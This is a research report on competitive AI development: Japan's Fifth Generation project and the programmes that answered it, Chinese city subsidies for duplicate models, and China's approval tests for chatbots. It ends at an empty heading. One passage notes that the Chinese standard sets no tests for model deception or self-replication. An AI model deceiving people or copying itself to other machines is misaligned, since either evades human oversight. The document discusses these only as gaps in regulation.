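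The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) ran the project from April 1982. ICOT belonged to Japanese electronics companies, which also supplied its staff. The IC2 Institute at the University of Texas puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

Japan itself showed little sign of hurry. A preliminary study lasted from 1979 to 1981, according to JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese computing organisation. The planners consulted foreign experts, announced the project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and invited Britain to take part.

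### Britain, Europe and the United States respond

A British mission of officials, academics and business representatives went to Tokyo that month to explore working with Japan. Britain then prepared its own programme. John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, chaired the committee that designed it. The government had formed the committee "in response to the Japanese programme for fifth-generation computers" (Alvey, 1983, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*).

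John Alvey's committee reported in October 1982, and the Alvey Programme began the next year. It covered chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction. The British government contributed £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). In *Policy-making in information technology* (1987), Keliher set out to explain why Margaret Thatcher's ministers, who preached withdrawal from the market, were putting money into one of its fastest-growing sectors.

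Europe's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and was much larger, at $1.5 billion over five years. Accounts of its origin differ. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven, an adviser to the European Commission, said the Commission set up ESPRIT in response to the Tokyo conference. European officials had left it, he said, believing that Japan had a better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, instead traces ESPRIT to the size of the American budget. Treleaven had some reason to credit Japan, because he was contributing to ICOT's own final evaluation, but both accounts could be right if Japan prompted the programme and the United States influenced its scale.

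In the United States, private companies moved first. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered 18 industry leaders in Florida early in 1982. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company owned by competing firms. Members paid for the projects they wanted and received exclusive use of the results for three years. Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, ran MCC. Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine* described Japan's plans as a "formidable" industrial threat and said the American share of a $92 billion computer market was at stake.

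The federal government's programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term military research. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. It aimed to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. The technology would give the Army a robotic vehicle, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant and the Navy a battle-management system.

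The yearly averages in the table are rough, because the sources convert currencies at different rates.

| Programme | Period | Budget | Average per year | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | $417 million | $42 million | A new kind of computer for processing knowledge |
| Alvey | Five years from 1983 | £350 million (about $500 million) | $100 million | A response to Japan |
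| ESPRIT | Five years from 1984 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Japan's possible lead in computers, according to Treleaven |
| MCC | First eight years from 1983 | $300 million | $38 million | Competing with Japan |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $100 million | Defence problems in the published plan, Japan before Congress |

On these figures, each of the three government programmes launched in response to the Fifth Generation project spent at least twice as much a year as it did. MCC spent about as much a year on average as the Japanese project, and its budget was approaching $70 million by 1985.

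### How Japan's project became a threat

The best-known warning about Japan came from Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher. He specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the Japanese project drew loosely on that work. Its planners had consulted him, and he gave an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, praising the project and calling for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, soon after Feigenbaum came home he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

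In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few such resources, therefore had to dominate the computer industry. If it succeeded, they wrote, Japan would become the leading industrial power and the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project, which they described as essential to national defence.

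Garvey interprets the book as a way to restore AI's funding. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers had won DARPA's money by promising thinking machines, and the agency cut its support when the machines did not appear. Researchers whose promises no longer persuaded funders could still warn that Japan would build such machines. In a 1983 review, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that leading American researchers had claimed to be close to the same goals 25 years earlier.

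Feigenbaum could have been sincere even if Garvey's interpretation is right. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and other researchers were alarmed too. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a large computing laboratory at MIT, feared that Japan would get American inventions to market first, and he wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them.

The book cannot have caused the American programmes, because both were under way before it appeared. Norris held his meeting in early 1982. Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, suggested a large new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. Kahn thought years of tight budgets had held back several fields that were ready for rapid progress. Norris told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he had worked on MCC "long before the Japanese appeared on the horizon". Yet MCC's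 members were very reluctant to share information with one another, and according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, he recruited them by reminding them of Japan's plan. The plan helped both men get money for projects they already had in mind.

Across the successive drafts of Kahn's proposal that Roland and Shiman compare, the core research changed much less than the reasons given for it. In September 1982 Kahn justified the cost by competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense".

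The argument that persuaded Congress was competition from Japan. Feigenbaum testified there, and in April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry in Silicon Valley". Cooper had asked for $50 million to begin the programme, and Battista recommended substantially more.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path, so they did not share this alarm. Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

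Hindsight may have influenced Cooper's admission that he had exaggerated to Congress. The two historians began their research in 1992, when the Japanese project was ending in disappointment, and Garvey notes that by then many Americans claimed never to have believed in the threat. But the admission does not flatter Cooper, and the changing drafts support his account.

### What the programmes delivered

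ICOT completed a prototype that combined the main results of ten years' work. The technology failed commercially, and American computer scientists came to call the project a failure. Garvey objects in a later article that MITI had never planned commercial products, so critics were judging the project by a goal that outsiders had given it.

Strategic Computing also missed its main goal. The 1983 plan called for a vehicle that could find its own way across 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved machine intelligence, though it produced some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the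 stronger ones under the name "high performance computing".

By March 1986, "beating Japan" was no longer among MCC's current objectives, according to *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986). Later that year, Inman announced that he was leaving. In Britain, the government gradually reduced the Alvey Programme's funding from 1988.

The most lasting result in Europe may have been cooperation. Fear of an outside rival seems to have helped European competitors work together. Treleaven wrote that before 1981 companies and universities there had little contact, even within one country. Afterwards joint research became the normal way to spend public money, and University College London worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

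Garvey complains that nobody held the Western programmes to the standard applied to Japan's. He quotes a participant at a 1985 conference who already considered Strategic Computing a success because "We've got the money". The complaint goes too far, since researchers from Manchester and Sussex officially evaluated Alvey while it was running (Policy@Manchester, *To every thing there is a season*, 2018), and DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, although it withdrew its support before they finished.

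### Safety and the missing review

Roland and Shiman describe no case in which DARPA shortened a safety test to catch up with Japan. There was little to test at first, because DARPA's programme paid for research and had no product to release.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began among staff at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, objected on safety grounds, warning that the programme would lead to "killer robots". Its members doubted that any software could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, and feared that errors in an automated missile-defence system could start a nuclear war. They objected to the programme's purpose, and more time for testing would not have resolved their concerns.

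An expert review came closer to being a skipped check, because it was not delivered until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, had asked the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to study military uses of the new computers. The board was broadly favourable, but two eminent computer engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented. They doubted that AI was ready, and Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve.

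Cooper had not waited for their opinion, but there is no evidence that Japan was the reason. He thought little of the Japanese threat, and he had another deadline because he planned to leave DARPA after exactly four years. He had not rushed the proposal either, which took about two years to get from Kahn's first suggestion to the president's signature. The case therefore shows two signs of racing, higher spending and, especially in Britain, timing set by a rival, but no clear sign that checks were shortened.

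### Ministries, companies and the profit motive

When Cooper and Kahn toured the country to test the idea of a large American programme, researchers were enthusiastic but companies were not. Cooper complained that companies had "no vision". Roland and Shiman think this unfair, because firms were already organising MCC and other joint ventures, and many disliked the red tape that came with government money. But they also point out that companies usually want marketable results within three to five years, which made them doubtful about long-range AI research. In this case, the pursuit of early profit discouraged firms from joining a race that a government agency wanted to run, which is evidence against the view that shareholders' demands drive racing.

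The governments still cared about profits for their national industries. Battista's warning to Cooper included what Japan had done to American carmakers. MITI's task was to promote Japanese industry, and Treleaven praised ICOT for quickly passing research from around the world to Japanese companies. Garvey calls the project the first large national AI effort "free from military influence and corporate profit motives". That fairly describes its research plan, but not the ministry that paid for it or the manufacturers that owned ICOT. DARPA's programme also had a military purpose, so it is better evidence that a state will race for reasons other than money.

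Governments had some opportunity to cooperate, although the chain of responses from Tokyo to London, Washington and Brussels looks like a coordination trap. Japan had invited Britain to join its project, but talks between the British computer maker ICL and Japan's Fujitsu suggested that joint work would be possible only in narrow areas. In the United States, Battista and others in Congress feared falling behind. Cooper and Kahn, who knew more about the Japanese project, believed that the United States was well ahead, but they stood to lose their budget by saying so.

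Openness about capabilities can prevent a race based on a mistake, as in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model. But Japan's openness did not reassure Congress, because some of the Americans best placed to correct lawmakers' mistake were asking them for money.

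## China's state laboratories and subsidised duplicate models

In China, dozens of city and provincial governments fund AI alongside the central government, whereas a single ministry backed Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Chinese governments compete with one another as well as with the United States. The officials who run these programmes can hope for promotion if a model succeeds, although they cannot keep the profits.

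### Laboratories that measured themselves against GPT-3

China's science ministry and the city of Beijing helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research institute, in 2018. The government gave it 340 million yuan (about $50 million) in 2018 and 2019, according to *Will Chinese AI pre-learning models outperform Google and Open AI models?* on the technology site TechRecipe, but the figure has no official confirmation.

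In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model that handled both text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* noted that this was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's largest Switch Transformer. Tsinghua University, where project leader Tang Jie was a professor, reported that the model's creators also stressed the tenfold lead over GPT-3.

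The comparison with GPT-3 exaggerated Wu Dao's advantage. GPT-3 used all its parameters for every word, whereas Wu Dao was a "mixture of experts", which uses only a few of its parts at a time and so can have ten times the parameters without needing ten times the computation. Wu Dao was less than 10 per cent larger than Google's model, which had the same kind of design.

BAAI's leaders and the state press presented Wu Dao as a national achievement. The state-run Global Times credited BAAI's training software with helping the model "break through foreign technological bottlenecks". BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said BAAI was building "a power plant for the future of AI", as quoted in VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*.

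BAAI clearly wanted to beat the standard set by foreign rivals, but there is less reason to think those rivals determined when it released its models. Wu Dao 2.0 came only three months after version 1.0, though BAAI unveiled it at its own annual conference, which gave the staff a deadline regardless of what OpenAI did. BAAI also stopped competing on size, and in 2023 it released Wu Dao 3.0, a family of much smaller open models.

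The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's backing, built InternLM, a 104-billion-parameter language model, with three universities and the listed company SenseTime. To gain publicity, the partners announced it on 7 June 2023, the first day of China's university entrance examinations, and advertised that it beat ChatGPT on Chinese exam questions.

Tang and his team also founded Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, but cities have competed for a share too. State-owned investors from Hangzhou backed its March 2025 funding round, and within weeks Zhuhai's Huafa Group added 500 million yuan and Chengdu 300 million. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because it has private as well as state shareholders, its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer behaves without a profit motive.

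### Counting the hundred models

After ChatGPT appeared, so many Chinese organisations announced language models that people called the competition the "hundred model war". Estimates of the number vary widely because they are based on different definitions.

A research institute under China's science ministry counted 79 AI models with more than one billion parameters by 28 May 2023 (林, TMTPost, 2023). CCID Consulting counted about 130 models launched by companies, universities and research institutes between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in 2023 (Caixin, *China's AI Race Turns to Drumming Up Adoption*, 2023).

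The institute's yearly figures, given in VOI's *More Than US, China Launched 79 Major Language Models*, suggest that ChatGPT sped up an existing trend. Chinese developers launched 30 models in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023, while American developers launched 30, 37 and 18. Chinese launches rose from more than two a month before ChatGPT to almost four a month afterwards. CCID's figure for 2023 is higher because launches jumped in June and July, because CCID counted more loosely, or both.

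China had more than 300 models by 2024, but government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT, according to the China Media Project. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, implied that many companies had built a model just to have one. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* puts the number of models approved by the regulator at 117. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives the largest total, 1,509 by July 2025, which probably includes many versions of the same models and many built for a single industry.

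Far fewer developers remain among the leaders. Soha's *AI Trung Quốc rơi vào “Khủng hoảng thừa”*, a Vietnamese account of the crowded market in September 2026, names nine: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Ant Group and MiniMax. These are only examples, but all nine are companies, and the state laboratories that led in 2021 are not among them.

### How a city pays for AI

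Chinese cities subsidise both the training and the use of AI models. A start-up usually rents time in a data centre to train its model, and if it holds a computing voucher, the city pays part of the bill. Some cities also issue vouchers to businesses that use AI models, which gives developers more customers.

The terms below come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development*, South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power* and an announcement by the development zone Beijing E-Town (2026).

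| Place | What the voucher helps to buy | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Computing time | Up to 30% of the rent, from a total of 600 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Use of another company's model | Up to 50% of the contract or 5 million yuan, from a total of 300 million yuan |
| Shenzhen | Computing time to train large models | Up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan each and a budget of 500 million yuan a year |
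| Beijing E-Town | Use of models bought through the zone's platform | Up to 65% |

At these rates, a start-up with a 10-million-yuan computing contract would pay as little as 4 million yuan in Shenzhen and 7 million in Shanghai. Both cities also subsidise training data, Shanghai with 100 million yuan in vouchers and Shenzhen with up to 50 million yuan a year. Shenzhen gives companies up to 3 million yuan if their AI computers, phones or wearable devices sell well enough.

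China Economic Review's *China offers AI ‘vouchers’ to start-ups* reports that at least 17 city governments have promised computing vouchers, typically worth 1 to 2 million yuan ($140,000 to $280,000). DeepSeek spent at least 5,000 times the value of such a voucher on computing infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. Vouchers of this size can keep a small developer in business but are too small to fund the development of a frontier model.

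Guidance funds provide larger sums. A government puts up part of the money, invites other investors to join and leaves managers to choose the companies. Governments have often required the managers to invest a certain amount locally, so a start-up that wants the money may have to open an office or move its headquarters there. In January 2025 China's cabinet told governments to stop setting up funds to lure companies.

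Martin Beraja and colleagues found in "Government as Venture Capitalists in AI" (2024) that these funds spread their money more widely across the country than private funds did. They also chose companies that looked weaker at the time, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. The companies' low starting point or further local help may partly explain this growth, but it is still a reason not to dismiss all the duplicated spending as waste. Private funds also tended to invest where government funds had already invested, so public money brought in more investors who wanted a return.

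Cities and provinces also supported data centres, many of which had too few customers. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited reports in the Chinese press that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle. That figure is the highest in circulation and does not come from an official survey. The authorities later began to sell the surplus, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says epoch-making technological transformation of AI can change the human*.

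Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* describes the vouchers as a way to fill these underused centres. China Economic Review gives nearly the opposite reason, that large technology companies had taken most of the scarce computing power and left little for start-ups. Both can be true, because a centre with older chips in a remote province is of little use to a company that needs the best chips or a fast connection to its customers. But if the vouchers do help to fill empty centres, cities are paying again for the mistake of building them.

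### Why officials copy one another

The economist Zhou Li-An offered an explanation for such duplication in 2004. Local officials compete for a small number of promotions, so each cares about how his area's growth compares with growth elsewhere. An official may therefore turn down a project that helps his city if it helps a rival's city more, and may copy a rival's project even if a different one would serve his city better.

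Suppose two mayors, neither of whom earns any profit from their city's projects, are competing for one promotion. The first opens an AI park that adds 2 points to her city's growth. The second could modernise his city's textile mills and add 1.2 points, or open his own AI park, which would split the market so that each park added 1 point. Modernising the mills would be better for his city and the country, but it would leave him in second place, so he builds the park. The two cities' combined gain falls from 3.2 points to 2.

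The evidence that economic growth wins promotions is mixed. Li and Zhou (2005) studied provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no such reward in rank within the Party's Central Committee, where connections counted for more. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) found a stronger link between growth and promotion at lower levels of government, which may explain part of the difference. None of these studies covered AI, but if the same pattern holds there, mayors and county leaders, who approve many of the AI parks, would have more reason to compete than provincial governors.

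A commentary in the Party's Economic Daily complained that some places start AI projects because others have, and judge officials by how fast they launch them, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國人工智慧熱潮 黨媒：地方跟風布局值得警惕*. The Taiwanese news site compared this with the case of Neta, an electric-car maker. Local governments with no background in car-making had courted Neta with subsidies, and it lost 18.3 billion yuan in three years.

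Officials may also be obeying Beijing rather than reacting to their neighbours. Analysts cited by Chinascope said that the central government's appeals had prompted the local investment. Figures from another industry show how hard it is to separate the two motives. Of 291 cities, 257 list the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis in their latest five-year plans, up from 23 in the previous plans (祝, 2026, *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声*). Beijing had made that industry a national priority in the meantime, so the cities could all have listed it without competing with one another.

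The models were less evenly spread. In 2023 Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang had the most models and had also bought the most AI servers, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models*. Local governments elsewhere could copy a data centre or an industrial park more easily than a research team.

### Beijing's warnings since 2025

In July 2025 Xi Jinping told a conference on cities that officials always proposed the same things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (translation from Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*, 2025). He also criticised officials who pushed through hasty projects and left before the consequences appeared, according to Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in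 EVs and AI*, which cites the Financial Times.

The following month Zhang Kailin, an official at the national planning agency, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach". Bloomberg's *China Warns Against ‘Disorderly Competition’ in Booming AI Race* (2025) noted that the government had published a plan to accelerate AI earlier that week. In December Beijing again told local governments to play to their own strengths, according to Caixin's *Tailoring Growth to Local Conditions* (2025).

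The warnings had limited effect. In 2026 cities from Wuhan to Chongqing were expanding their plans for AI and chips, and analysts quoted in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* feared another round of overcapacity. The government was also preparing to invest about 2 trillion yuan in data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 24 часа's *Китай представи стратегия за по-дълбока интеграция на изкуствения интелект и телекомуникационния сектор*.

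On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet threatened to hold officials responsible for major losses caused by blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026). Xi had warned against investment rushes as early as March 2024, according to 联合早报's *中国发文推动新质生产力 盲目投资造成重大损失将追责*, but that warning carried no penalty. On 20 October the planning agency said provincial planners would have to supervise their cities' plans. The penalty may be hard to apply, because losses often appear only after the official responsible has moved to another post.

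A week after the October document, Xi visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind and solar power. Companies including Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek had brought 89 data-centre projects there, worth more than 500 billion yuan, according to 联合早报's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*. Xi wanted the computing power, but in places suited to supplying it. He asked for the remaining projects to be finished on schedule. *知己、知位与知合* (何, 2026) quotes him as saying on the same visit that his greatest worry about new industries was still disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then scatters.

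### Racing or waste

A city that opens the country's fortieth AI park wants a share of a popular industry, or at least to avoid being the only city without a park. It isn't racing to be first. If the park then stands empty, the city has wasted money without bringing powerful AI any closer. Much of the duplication is of this kind, including many of the models that Li thought companies had built just to have one.

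Duplication becomes racing when a government spends more or moves faster because a rival might take something the government can't get back, such as a promising company. The bids for Zhipu in March 2025 may be an example, though no published message shows that Zhuhai or Chengdu invested because Hangzhou had. The clearest of the four signs is spending, which rose in many cities at once and kept rising after Beijing objected. The Economic Daily's complaint suggests that rivalry between officials caused some of the increase, but obedience to Beijing probably contributed too.

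Launch dates are weaker evidence. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory compared their models with American ones but launched them on dates that suited their own publicity. Soha reports that three companies, Xiaomi, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced new models within hours of one another on 22 September 2026, but they may have chosen the date independently.

No Chinese city is known to have cut a safety check to get ahead of another. Cities have little opportunity to do so, because the national regulator decides whether a public chatbot may launch. Officials do seem to have skipped economic checks, since the planning agency now insists that cities first establish whether they have the conditions for a project.

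In this case, the companies that receive the money seek profit, while the people who give it do not. Those companies now compete largely on price. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.3 Flash outperforms the previous version at a tenth of the cost, while Alibaba charges 1 yuan per million tokens of input for one of its models. Public money may keep more companies in the race by letting them survive such prices for longer than private investors would allow. Private investors were already losing patience in 2026, when falling share prices wiped out about $480 billion of market value in an index of Chinese AI and chip companies, according to The Week's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*.

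The officials' behaviour is better evidence for the coordination-trap account. They have no shares in the projects, yet they appear to duplicate one another's work even when all of them would gain from dividing it up. One important difference from rival laboratories or states is that a higher authority can punish them. Beijing first asked them to stop and later threatened their careers, as one would expect if they were in a coordination trap that appeals to good sense had failed to end.

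Beijing has used its authority over mayors to limit waste, not to slow AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, some Chinese researchers and state-media commentators objected that China could lose ground to the United States, according to Soha. No body has the authority over the Chinese and US governments that Beijing has over China's mayors.

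## China's approval rules as a brake on releases

Chinese cities pay companies to build AI models, but a national regulator decides when those companies may open them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, has done so since August 2023. Its approval rules apply to state-backed laboratories as well as private firms.

### Who must file

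The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. On 10 July it and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures took effect on 15 August.

Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that this generally covers every generative AI product open to the public, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. Providers that break the rules risk a warning, an order to correct the fault or, in serious cases,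 suspension of the service.

Most providers have to file twice. The first filing describes the algorithm and is largely a formality, according to ChinaTalk. The second covers the generative AI service and is much harder, because officials test the model directly, often in several rounds. The Chinese term means "filing", but it works as an approval because a public service may not operate without it.

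A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model registers with the regulator's local office and does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

### How a new chatbot gets approved

The Guangzhou city government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps for a company in the city that has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a chatbot.

The company first collects a form from the provincial office, then tests the model and writes a safety assessment report. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version of the technical standard from a national cybersecurity committee, let companies do the assessment themselves or hire an outside assessor. If a company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance all had to sign the report.

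The company sends the report to the provincial office with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for the workers who label training data. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters on and one with them off, so officials can separate the model's own behaviour from what the filters catch.

The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own tests. If the chatbot fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once it passes, the CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and tests the model again. If the chatbot passes this review, it gets a number and goes on a public list; otherwise it has to go through the filing again.

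### What the tests cover

The current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped to draft it, so some of the companies that must pass the tests also helped to write them. The table gives the main thresholds.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
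|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of such content |
| Answers, checked by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
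| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company could easily pass the first refusal test by blocking every question about politics. The second test prevents this, because the model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

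Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, seven concern other people's rights, and two concern accuracy and usefulness in fields such as medicine. Three of the first eight are political in a narrow sense: subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. Others include terrorism, pornography and false information.

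The standard emphasises some risks by requiring more questions about them. A company needs at least 50 questions for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others, for a total of at least 1,130. Core-values risks account for 400 of these, or 35 per cent, and the three plainly political risks for 150, or 13 per cent. Among the questions that the model should refuse, the core-values share is 47 per cent.

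The 31 risks do not include dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or copy itself to other machines. Officials might catch instructions for a weapon under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require a test of how much a model could help an attacker. In 2024, TC260 included one sentence telling providers to watch for deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no threshold, and the requirements of the 2025 standard omit the sentence. A model with the hacking abilities that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra could pass every test in the table.

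### How long approval takes

Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Until then, only invited testers and business customers could use it. The Measures can explain only part of this delay, because the CAC had not published even a draft when Baidu unveiled the chatbot, and the final rules took effect only 16 days before it opened to the public. Officials may have held the chatbot back informally while they wrote the rules, but Baidu may also have wanted time to improve it. Baidu kept developing its models in the meantime and announced a stronger one, Ernie 3.5, in June.

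Later delays are hard to measure because the CAC's list shows when a service passed but not when the company applied. The Measures set no deadline for a decision. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for an app that uses an approved model. At first, approvals came in batches, in August and November 2023 and January 2024, according to *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (林, 2024), so a company that narrowly missed one may have waited another two months.

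Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports that Apple completed its Chinese filing only in July 2026, along with six other phone brands. The filing process may not explain the whole delay, because Apple was also reportedly relying on Alibaba's Qwen for the part that runs in data centres.

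The number of approvals has grown every year. The table draws on *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | New services filed | Average per month | Total services | Total apps using filed models |
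|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 | Not given |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 435 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services, which is not the same as the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). They also don't show that approval has become quicker, since more companies may be applying. If a filing does take three to six months, roughly 200 to 400 services are waiting at any time at the July to October 2026 rate of about 64 a month.

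The delay seems to affect mainly a service's first launch. The standard requires providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, although DeepSeek and Xiaomi both released new models in September. Some new versions may be among the 133 new filings in those two months, but established developers probably update their chatbots without going through the whole process each time. If so, the rules delay newcomers more than they delay the leading companies.

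### What companies can do without approval

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as exempting research and internal use. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, use it to speed up its own research and sell it abroad. Liang reportedly considers speeding up DeepSeek's own research the first purpose of each new model.

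Business use is exempt on the same condition. A bank can give its staff a chatbot without filing, but the exemption no longer applies if it offers the chatbot to customers. Selling access through a programming interface also counts as providing a service.

The Measures do not mention open weights. As worded, they let a developer publish a model for anyone to download, but whoever uses it to run a public service in China must file. In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against misuse of AI, and its targets included poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The campaign also targeted services that had failed to file, which suggests that some providers launch without permission.

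### Rules added since 2025

China has added several rules since 2025, but most of them also apply to services that are already public or about to be. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, the article provides for state support of the technology and emphasizes ethics, risk monitoring and safety. It does not require developers to get permission to train a model.

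The second AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and sets no test that a model must pass before launch. Another guide from the same month covers when providers should report an emergency. Mondaq lists serious breaches of socialist core values and large data leaks among the incidents that providers may have to report immediately.

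Separate rules that took effect in July 2026 add requirements for human-like services, such as companion chatbots. The CAC listed one such service among its approvals for September and October.

A draft on ethics review, published in August 2025, would go further because it covers research and development. Projects on merging humans with machines, influencing public opinion or highly autonomous decision-making would need a second review by experts, which could delay some work before any product exists. But the list does not include training a large general model, so a developer could still build one without the second review.

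### Political control and competition with the United States

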